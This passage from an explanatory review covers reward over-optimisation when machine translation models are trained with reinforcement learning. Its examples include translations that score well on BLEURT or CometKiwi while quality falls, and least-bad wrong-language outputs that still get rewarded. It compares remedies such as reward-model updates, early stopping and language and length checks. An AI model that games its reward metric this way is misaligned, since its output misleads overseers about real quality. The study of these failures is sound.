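The first update to the reward model improved the translation model, which now outperformed one trained only to copy GPT-4o's translations. After the second update, GPT-4o rated the translations lower, while their CometKiwi score rose slightly. If GPT-4o's ratings are accurate, updating the reward model only delayed the decline. However, GPT-4o also produced the translations used as the standard, so its ratings may partly reflect similarity to its own style.

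Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model leaves too much freedom, so they train it to predict BLEU as well. On Chinese–English news, BLEU fell from 28.3 to 26.7 between the first and third rounds without this addition. With it, BLEU rose from 29.5 to 33.4, and CometKiwi ended slightly higher too. But they tested the addition only on news and measured only BLEU and CometKiwi, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the decline measured with GPT-4o in the subtitles.

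Other developers replace the metric with a language model that follows more detailed instructions. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines separate scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness. *GRRM* (2026) trains a reward model to rank a group of translations together, because models that score one translation at a time often miss small differences between them. The paper acknowledges that the best translation in a poor group then gets a high reward. GRPO has the same limitation with any metric because it subtracts the group's average, so if all eight translations are in the wrong language, the least bad one still becomes more probable.

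### Early stopping and the choice between remedies

Developers can also stop training before quality declines. In two of the three settings where He and colleagues saw over-optimisation, BLEURT rose before it fell, so an earlier version would have been better than the last. In the third, BLEURT fell from the start, so stopping early could at best have recovered the original model, whereas the checks turned the loss into a gain.

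Early stopping also requires a measure that can detect the decline. Shu and colleagues kept the version with the highest BLEURT score on held-out sentences, but BLEURT was also the reward, so this could not have detected exploitation of BLEURT. With RIVAL, selecting by CometKiwi would have kept the version after the second update, but GPT-4o rated the version before it higher. Human ratings at several points during training would be the best guide, but the human evaluations in these studies cover only finished models.

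The evidence is strongest for language and length checks. They need no references, and the faults they prevent are obvious without a learned metric. They should probably be part of any training on a metric, although language identification is unreliable for languages with very little data. Normalising each reward separately is also easy to add, but it matters only when several rewards have different scales.

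The best way to deal with subtler errors is less clear. Word alignment worked well in WALAR, but it could penalise a good free translation whose words don't match the source one by one. For example, "predictably" matches neither word of "mit Ansage" exactly, while the literal "with announcement" matches both. BLEU can also penalise free translations, and it needs a reference for every training source. Updating the reward model can in principle correct faults that nobody anticipated, but it requires better translations to compare with. If those come from another language model, the reward model may also learn to reward that model's mistakes.
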